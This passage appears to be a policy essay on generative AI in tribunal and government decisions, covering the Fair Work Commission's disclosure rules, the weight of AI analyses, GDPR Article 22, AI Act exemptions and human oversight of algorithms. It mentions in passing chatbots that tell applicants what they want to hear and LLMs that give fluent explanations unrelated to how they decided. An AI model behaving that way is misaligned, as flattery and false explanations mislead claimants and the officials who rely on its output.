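The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) sets out three requirements for anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Australian tribunal. The requirements have applied since October 20, 2026.

1. They must disclose when and how they used it.
2. They must check that the document is correct and relevant.
3. If it is a witness statement, it must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words.

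A person must do the checking, because the Commission doesn't accept one AI tool's verification of another. Professional representatives must also link to every case they cite. The Commission may ignore a document that breaks the rules, order costs or dismiss the case. It promises not to treat a document less favourably merely because someone disclosed AI use. This is sensible, since Pivot found that applicants are more willing to disclose AI use if they expect no penalty.

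Disclosure alone seems unlikely to reduce the number of weak claims. Khan could have ticked the box truthfully and still had the date wrong. By the time people reach the form, a chatbot may already have persuaded them to apply. In *FWC's guidance note forces applicants to 'stand behind' AI* (McNamara, 2026), a senior counsel says applicants will no longer be able to rely on a tool that only tells them what they want to hear. But applicants who believe such a tool won't know they are relying on one.

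A better form could catch some of these mistakes. McNamara (2026) reports in *AI, admin, and accessibility* that the Commission already received about 73% of dismissal applications through its online portal in May, and has since moved the unfair dismissal process online. An online form could, without any AI, ask for the start date and the date of notice, calculate the time between them, and warn an applicant in Khan's position before he files. The form should still let the applicant continue, because the dates may be in dispute.

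*UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that the heads of Britain's employment tribunals told judges in June 2026 to take a stricter approach to interim relief. The stricter approach targets the procedure that people were overusing and does not affect ordinary claims.

Page limits are cruder, though they save officials' time. They fall hardest on people who write without a chatbot, because a chatbot can cut 27 pages to two in seconds. It would be fairer to limit only the length of the argument and let people attach as much evidence as they need.

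Fees deter good claims as well as bad ones. Britain charged up to £1,200 to take a claim to an employment tribunal hearing from 2013 until 2017. Claims fell by about two-thirds, and the Supreme Court struck the fees down because they denied people access to justice. The court saw no sign that the fees had mainly kept out weak claims. Costs orders like Khan's are better targeted, because they fall on people whose unreasonable conduct has cost the other side money.

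The Australian tribunal is also trying early human contact. In a pilot scheme, staff aim to speak to both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied in writing, and early results suggest that they can finish many cases quickly. A conversation may help where another letter can't, because the applicant has to explain the problem without a chatbot's help. But Hall & Wilcox report that conciliators noticed some applicants becoming more polished after a break, which suggests they had consulted a chatbot.

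### When machines write to machines

HRD reports that employers have started using the same tools to draft their replies. The Commission is building an AI assistant to check agreements between employers and their workforces before its staff do, and was considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. Patients can already use AI to answer a refusal that an AI proposed, as Medicare's pilot shows. One model could write a complaint, another summarise it, and a third draft the rejection.

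The time it takes to read complaints pushes institutions in this direction. At two minutes a page, a person needs almost an hour to read the 27-page bin complaint, while ChatGPT wrote Hatcher's fictional claim in less than ten minutes. In an office with thousands of complaints, staff can't read fast enough to keep up.

An automated exchange might be fine for simple matters. If the council's records confirm that a bin lorry missed a street, a machine could book another collection without anyone reading a 27-page complaint, which would probably please the resident. The exchange is riskier when both sides' models make the same mistake. If the complainant's model and the official's model both count service from the wrong date, their agreement will look like confirmation. LLMs often make the same errors, so this could be fairly common.

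A summary can also leave out the one unusual sentence that matters. Suppose a benefit claimant's long, formal letter mentions in passing that she has stopped taking her medicine because she can't afford it. A person reading the letter might notice that sentence, but a summary of her grounds of appeal might omit it because it isn't a ground of appeal.

The people still reading would mostly be those who sign the decision. The Commission rules out using generative AI to make decisions under the workplace laws it applies, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, so a member still has to decide. But a member who reads only summaries of the claim and the reply has reviewed two AI-generated accounts of the dispute. To decide the case themselves, members need to read the original decision, the evidence on the disputed points and whatever the complainant wrote in their own words. Adding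 a short box to the form that asks "What happened, and what do you want us to do?" would help, although some people would paste in an answer from ChatGPT.

### How much weight an AI analysis deserves

An official who receives an AI analysis should probably give weight only to the points they can check. The AI's overall verdict should carry no weight. The four sentences below, from an imaginary complaint, show how this might work.

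| Sentence in the analysis | What the official can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The applicant had completed six months' service." | Compare the start date with the date of notice |
| "The refusal applies the 2023 policy, but the claim dates from 2025." | Read both policies |
| "An earlier ruling requires the agency to give reasons." | Find the ruling and see whether it says so |
| "The decision was unreasonable and should be reversed." | Look for the reasons behind it |

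If the agency did apply the wrong policy, that is true no matter who noticed it. The fourth sentence adds nothing, because the official doesn't know what the complainant asked the AI, what they left out, or how many times they tried.

The more times someone asks a chatbot about a decision, the more likely they are to get an answer that finds fault with it. Suppose a chatbot would find fault with a sound decision 30% of the time. Someone who asks five differently worded questions, with independent results, has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one answer that finds fault. They can then submit that answer and delete the others. They need not be dishonest, since most people who get an unwelcome answer will feel that they explained the problem badly and try again.

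One objection is that this throws away useful information. If an AI is better than the official at a certain kind of judgement, its verdict ought to count even when nobody can check each step. That is a good reason for the institution to run the AI itself, with the whole file and a question it settled in advance, rather than trust an answer that one side selected.

Points that matter but have no factual answer are harder to deal with. A complainant may argue that a penalty is far too harsh for a small mistake, or that a rule makes no sense in her circumstances. No document will settle that, but the official can still follow the argument, test it against similar cases and decide whether it is persuasive, just as they would if a neighbour had suggested it to her. So "checkable" has to include reasoning that a person can assess, as well as dates and citations. It excludes the claim that something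 must be right because an AI concluded it.

Checking a letter with 40 points takes over three hours at five minutes a point. An institution could ask complainants to name their three strongest points and promise to check those first, which would take 15 minutes. If all three rest on invented rulings, the official has good reason to ask the complainant to correct the rest before checking further. Rejecting the whole complaint would go too far, because the complainant may still have a valid case that the chatbot argued badly.

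Officials also should not hold the writing style against the person. Ombudsman Western Australia lists very formal language, rigid structure and repeated phrases among the signs of AI writing, but a nervous person writing to the government in a second language may write the same way. Even if an official correctly identifies AI writing, that doesn't show whether the agency applied the wrong policy.

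A free chatbot that saw only half of an agency's letter may raise three bad points and miss the agency's real mistake. If an official answers all three points correctly but never looks at the decision itself, the reply will be accurate but the mistake will remain.

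## The law: who can demand a review, by a human or by a machine

A claimant can send an agency an AI's analysis of its decision, but can seldom, if ever, make the agency run its own machine check. The right to have a person review a machine's decision is common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents on human oversight and found that 20 of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition. Under EU rules amended in 2025, consumers who settle a dispute out of court can ask for a person to review an automated outcome.

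The nearest legal equivalent of a right to machine review is probably a prisoner's right to a DNA test. Every American state has a law that lets some convicted people ask a court for one, and the result can undo a jury's verdict. But unlike a chatbot's opinion that a decision was unfair, a DNA test answers a narrow question, such as whose blood was on a shirt, and scientists know how often it goes wrong.

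### What people can demand in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it with suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

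Article 22 of the GDPR can apply when software reviews a human decision. If an official awards a benefit and software then cancels it, Article 22 should apply, because the software made the decision that hurts the claimant. It normally doesn't apply if the software only objects and an official reconsiders the case, though the official may have to do more than sign off on the objection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

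The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 that would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that the changes still had to pass through the EU's legislative process.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, UK organisations have been allowed to automate most significant decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

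The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in schools, workplaces, benefit offices and courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, but a person affected by a decision can't use it to demand a review. Article 86 lets that person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), but it doesn't require the organisation to decide again.

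Articles 14 and 86 were both due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed many of the duties because the technical standards were late. For stand-alone systems, the amended *Article 113* delays Article 14 and the rules that define which systems are high-risk until December 2, 2027. It doesn't delay Article 86, which therefore seems to apply already. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it until the rules defining those systems apply.

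| Law | What an affected person can demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention in a solely automated decision, and a chance to contest it | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same, plus information about the decision | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | August 2026 on paper, perhaps December 2027 in practice |

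AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR right mainly concerns automated decisions, so the article should matter most when a person made the decision with an AI's help.

### The exemption for systems that look for unusual decisions

The part of the AI Act that comes closest to describing algorithmic review is an exemption from its high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3)(c), a system can be exempt if its purpose is to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 6*). It must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

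The developer decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can fine a developer who misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. An exempt system isn't high-risk, so Articles 14 and 86 don't apply to it. If such a system flagged a student's grade and the grade was then lowered, the student could not use Article 86 to find out that software had prompted the change.

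The final phrase of the exemption could mean either that the system must not influence the assessment at all, or that it may do so as long as a person reviews the matter properly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adopt the more permissive reading, subject to three limits.

1. The person must have finished the assessment before the system examines it.
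2. The system may compare the decision with earlier ones, but may not work out criteria from them and propose a new decision.
3. The human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and must consider what the original decision-maker considered as well as the system's output.

The Act's example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. In the Commission's version, an instructor who has always given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to students who completed it in the same way. The software flags the change, and a human assessor investigates and may adjust the grades. The developer could lose the exemption if this arrangement changed even slightly.

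| What the software does | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| After grading is finished, shows an assessor which grades look unusual and why | Exempt, if the assessor examines the work properly |
| Warns the teacher while she is still grading | Not exempt, because the assessment isn't complete |
| Recommends raising an essay from 58 to 72 | Not exempt, because it proposes a new assessment |
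| Sends a list of changes that the assessor approves without reading the essays | Not exempt, because nobody has properly reviewed them |
| Rates the teacher's character or reliability | Not exempt, because this is profiling |

Chinese courts' warnings about unusual rulings would often fail the first limit, because they can reach a judge who is still drafting.

Even a system that passes all these tests can influence the results by determining which cases a person reviews. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays have grades that are too low, and the software flags 100 essays, 60 of them correctly. An assessor carefully rereads all 100 and corrects the 60. The other 140 essays keep grades that are too low because the software didn't flag them.

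The system can also influence a teacher's future grades. Suppose students' grades have a standard deviation of 10 points and each class has 25 students. Class averages will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 / √25 = 2 points. If the software flags any class whose average is more than 4 points from the expected one, it will flag about 5% of ordinary classes, or 15 a year in a college with 300 classes. A teacher who dislikes being questioned can avoid this by keeping the average at its usual level, even when a class is unusually weak. The exemption concerns completed assessments, so it does little about the pressure on later grades.

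The Commission's treatment of profiling is also hard to apply. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. The Commission says a tool that checks recruiters' decisions and evaluates their personal characteristics engages in profiling, but it exempts the grading tool, which analyses each instructor's record over time. Yet finding that an instructor has become unusually harsh also looks like evaluating performance. The safest design would probably attach each flag to a decision rather than to the person who made it.

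Some checking systems may qualify for a different exemption, which covers AI that improves the result of a completed human activity. According to the European Commission, lawmakers deliberately chose "improve" rather than "review", so the system may refine the work but not materially change the result. A tool that looks for contradictions in finished work could qualify. So could one that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft hasn't addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

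One of the Commission's examples seems to go much further than refining a result. An exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating, and an AI analyses the student's behaviour and reports that it is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this use because it improves the supervisor's work. But the report could turn a vague suspicion into a formal accusation, and analysing a student's keystrokes for signs of dishonesty resembles profiling.

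The European Commission says the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, so these examples may change.

### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

Human review is a safeguard only if people can do it properly. Green argues that most research shows they can't reliably provide the oversight that policies require. Worse, he thinks these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a bad system by saying a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

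A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Let e be the share of a machine's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects, and d the share of right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. The overseer improves accuracy only if

ec > (1 − e)d.

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time, and its overseer corrects half of its wrong answers but also changes a tenth of its right ones. For every 100 decisions, the overseer corrects five and spoils nine. To reduce errors overall, the overseer must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the required ratio rises to 49, so oversight gets harder as machines improve.

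The person who rules on a machine's objection has one advantage over most of the overseers Green discusses, because they can compare the objection with an existing human decision. If the original decision-maker recorded good reasons, the reviewer can weigh them against the machine's. That might make the reviewer less likely to defer to the machine, but the Kenyan and baseball evidence concerns people who responded to machines themselves, so it doesn't settle how well a third person would judge between human and machine.

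Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, that it improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A school authority that wanted to use an algorithm to check teachers' grading would therefore need evidence that its assessors could tell the algorithm's correct flags from its mistaken ones.

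Green's test would have stopped the grant review at the humanities endowment, where nobody tested anything in advance. Testing would also take time, during which an agency with a poor record of unaided decisions could continue as before. The test requires evidence about the new algorithm but not about the officials it would check, and a fairer comparison would measure how well both perform.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person is for. Adding a person is usually meant to combine the strengths of people and machines, but it creates problems of its own, such as when the person has too little time to understand what the machine did.

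"Humans in the Loop" (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for a person in an automated decision process. The person may be there to correct errors, keep things running when the machine fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. They may also be there to slow the process down, help people deal with the system, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear. A person who corrects errors needs expertise, the file and enough time, while one who is meant to make a claimant feel heard needs to meet the claimant. If the law only requires "a human", an agency can comply by appointing someone who can do neither.

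Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention but does not specify what the human must do. The Commission is more precise in its reading of the grading exemption, where it expects the reviewer to consider the evidence behind the original decision.

In a 2023 article on institutionalised distrust, Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies limit the damage officials can do through measures such as fixed terms, shared decisions and court review, and he argues that rules on AI oversight should do the same for overseers. The AI Act has one such rule, which normally requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote facial recognition before an organisation acts on it.

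A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each independently misses 30% of the machine's errors, 9% will get past both, but if both are afraid of contradicting the software, nearly 30% could. An agency could measure this overlap by planting known errors, as it could with an AI reviewer.

### A right to a human decision, or to a good machine one

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most direct challenge to laws like Article 22 in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considers the main reasons for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. People are not always more accurate than machines. They make many decisions without giving those affected a hearing or useful reasons, and officials, like machines, judge individuals by generalising from others. He therefore prefers to limit machines to tasks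 they can technically do well, and to give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, predicted risks are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome happens. Among defendants with a predicted 30% risk of missing court, about 30% should miss it. A defendant in that group who would certainly have returned to court can't show that the prediction was badly calibrated, because it may be accurate for the group. The right Huq proposes covers more than statistical calibration. He also wants it to address discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

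In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a judge of the UK's Supreme Court, bases one reply on dignity. He argues that a hearing has value apart from the information it produces, because the person experiences being listened to by another human being. He adds that models usually predict future behaviour from past behaviour, so using them can mean failing to treat people as capable of change. The argument is strong for decisions about parole or a child's care, but weaker for a tax calculation. It also doesn't help much when the human decision-maker only signs a file that nobody has read.

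Another reply is that an official can explain why one fact outweighed another, and a court can hold the official to that explanation. Some machine-learning systems can't explain their decisions this way, and an LLM can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Huq's supporters can respond that people also invent reasons after deciding. English courts deal with this by being suspicious of reasons that officials add later, and Lord Sales thinks they should be equally careful with later explanations of automated decisions. He also accepts that a well-designed system could leave a better record of how it decided than a person would.

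Accountability is a more practical reason for the law to keep people involved. If Parliament gives a power to a particular minister or official, that person generally can't hand it to somebody else, and Lord Sales doubts that permission to delegate to staff would automatically cover a machine. But accountability requires somebody to answer for the decision, and that person doesn't always have to have made it. The endowment ruling held officials responsible for ChatGPT's classifications, whether or not anyone had thought about them.

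These replies support a human decision only in some kinds of case. Green, citing Huq, also accepts that a general right to one may be unwise, but argues that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement.

None of the three is a good objection to a machine check that the affected person requests after a human decision. The person has had a hearing, an official has given reasons, and the same official or a colleague remains responsible. The stronger objections are that the machine may be unreliable and that examining the possible errors it flags takes time.

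Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year, 10% of them wrongly, and every refused claimant asks for a machine check. The machine flags as mistakes 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones.

- Objections to wrong refusals: 10,000 × 0.70 = 7,000
- Objections to right refusals: 90,000 × 0.10 = 9,000

The machine flags 16,000 refusals as mistaken, and is right about 44% of them. If officials spend an hour on each, the agency needs about ten more full-time staff. The money would be well spent if the officials recognise most of the 7,000 mistakes, but not if they defer to the machine and reverse all 16,000 refusals. The machine also misses 3,000 wrongly refused claimants. Because it would appear to have approved their refusals, they should keep their ordinary right of appeal.

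Under a workable right to machine review, the review would be advisory, and the right would apply only where the agency had published the machine's error rates on similar cases. Any duty on company directors to consult an AI would be different, because they would owe it to their company rather than to the people their decisions affect.

### How courts may adapt

People can already challenge government decisions in court, and judges will have to decide how machine review fits into that process. In England, courts conducting a judicial review mainly consider whether an official acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and don't usually make the decision again themselves. Lord Sales shows how existing principles could apply to AI, and several of them are relevant to an official who receives a machine's objection.

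An official with discretion must consider each case on its merits. An official who reverses a decision whenever the software flags it as wrong has effectively handed that discretion to the software. Lord Sales suggests that where officials have discretion, the law may allow AI only as an aid, for example to raise "red flags" for a person to examine. That person should have the authority and competence to change the result, should consider all the relevant data and should be able to show that the oversight was real.

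Courts also value consistency, which is a reason to use software to look for unusual decisions. If an agency has a policy on how to treat applications, applicants are often entitled to have the agency follow it, and software can compare far more decisions than an official can. But an English court held in 1962 that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". An official who changes a decision only because it is unusual would break this rule.

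English law may also offer a route to something like a right to machine review. Officials must take reasonable steps to find the information they need before deciding. Lord Sales mentions this duty as a reason for officials to investigate the risk of bias in an AI system they plan to use. If a reliable, cheap machine check became standard, a claimant might argue that an official who ignored it had not taken reasonable steps. Lord Sales doesn't make this argument, and it would be hard to win now because courts give officials a lot of freedom to decide how much to investigate.

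Claimants who suspect that a machine played a part in a decision must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months at most, which may not be long enough to find out how a secret system works. Judges rarely hear witnesses in these cases and don't normally order agencies to hand over documents. Lord Sales proposes that courts extend the deadline where appropriate, admit more expert evidence and expect agencies to disclose how a system works before the claim begins. If there are signs of a wider fault, he would consider requiring the agency to explain the system rather than the claimant to prove that it is defective.

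Choosing a remedy is also difficult, because the same fault may have affected thousands of people. A court could overwhelm the agency by cancelling every decision, but if it corrects only the claimant's, the other people affected are left with unlawful decisions. Lord Sales suggests orders that give an agency time to repair a system that generally works, instead of scrapping it.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a larger change for the United States, in which courts would defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". It would replace the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The Court has also reduced agencies' independence. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

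An agency would keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, its test results, how staff monitor it and which version they used. If an update changed the system so much that it effectively applied a different rule, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. For example, if an agency replaced the LLM that checks its benefit awards and the share flagged rose from 8% to 12%, a programme with a million awards would have 40,000 more in doubt under the same written rules.

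Caputo's proposal is attractive because one audit can cover many decisions. Judges wouldn't have to study a model's workings in every case, and agencies would have a reason to test their systems. Lord Sales reports that the UK's Supreme Court has warned against asking judges to use statistics to decide whether a policy creates too much risk of unfairness. Auditors would do most of this analysis under the proposal, and judges would check whether it met the required standard.

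An audit of a system doesn't show that the system was right about a particular person. If an agency makes a million decisions with a system that is 95% accurate, 50,000 of them will be wrong. Courts could reasonably defer to the audit when a claimant challenges the system as a whole, but not when she shows that the system misread her file. The audit's value also depends on who performs it. An agency that chooses its own auditor and test cases could earn deference by testing only what its system does well, so somebody else would have to set the standards.

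Caputo also expects courts, Congress and the public to use AI to examine agencies' reasoning. A judge could ask an LLM to search a 10,000-page record for evidence that contradicts the agency's main assumption. The court would then be invoking an advisory review, and its judges would be responsible for the result. As with other reviews of this kind, both sides would need to see the judge's question and the LLM's answer, in this case before the judgment.
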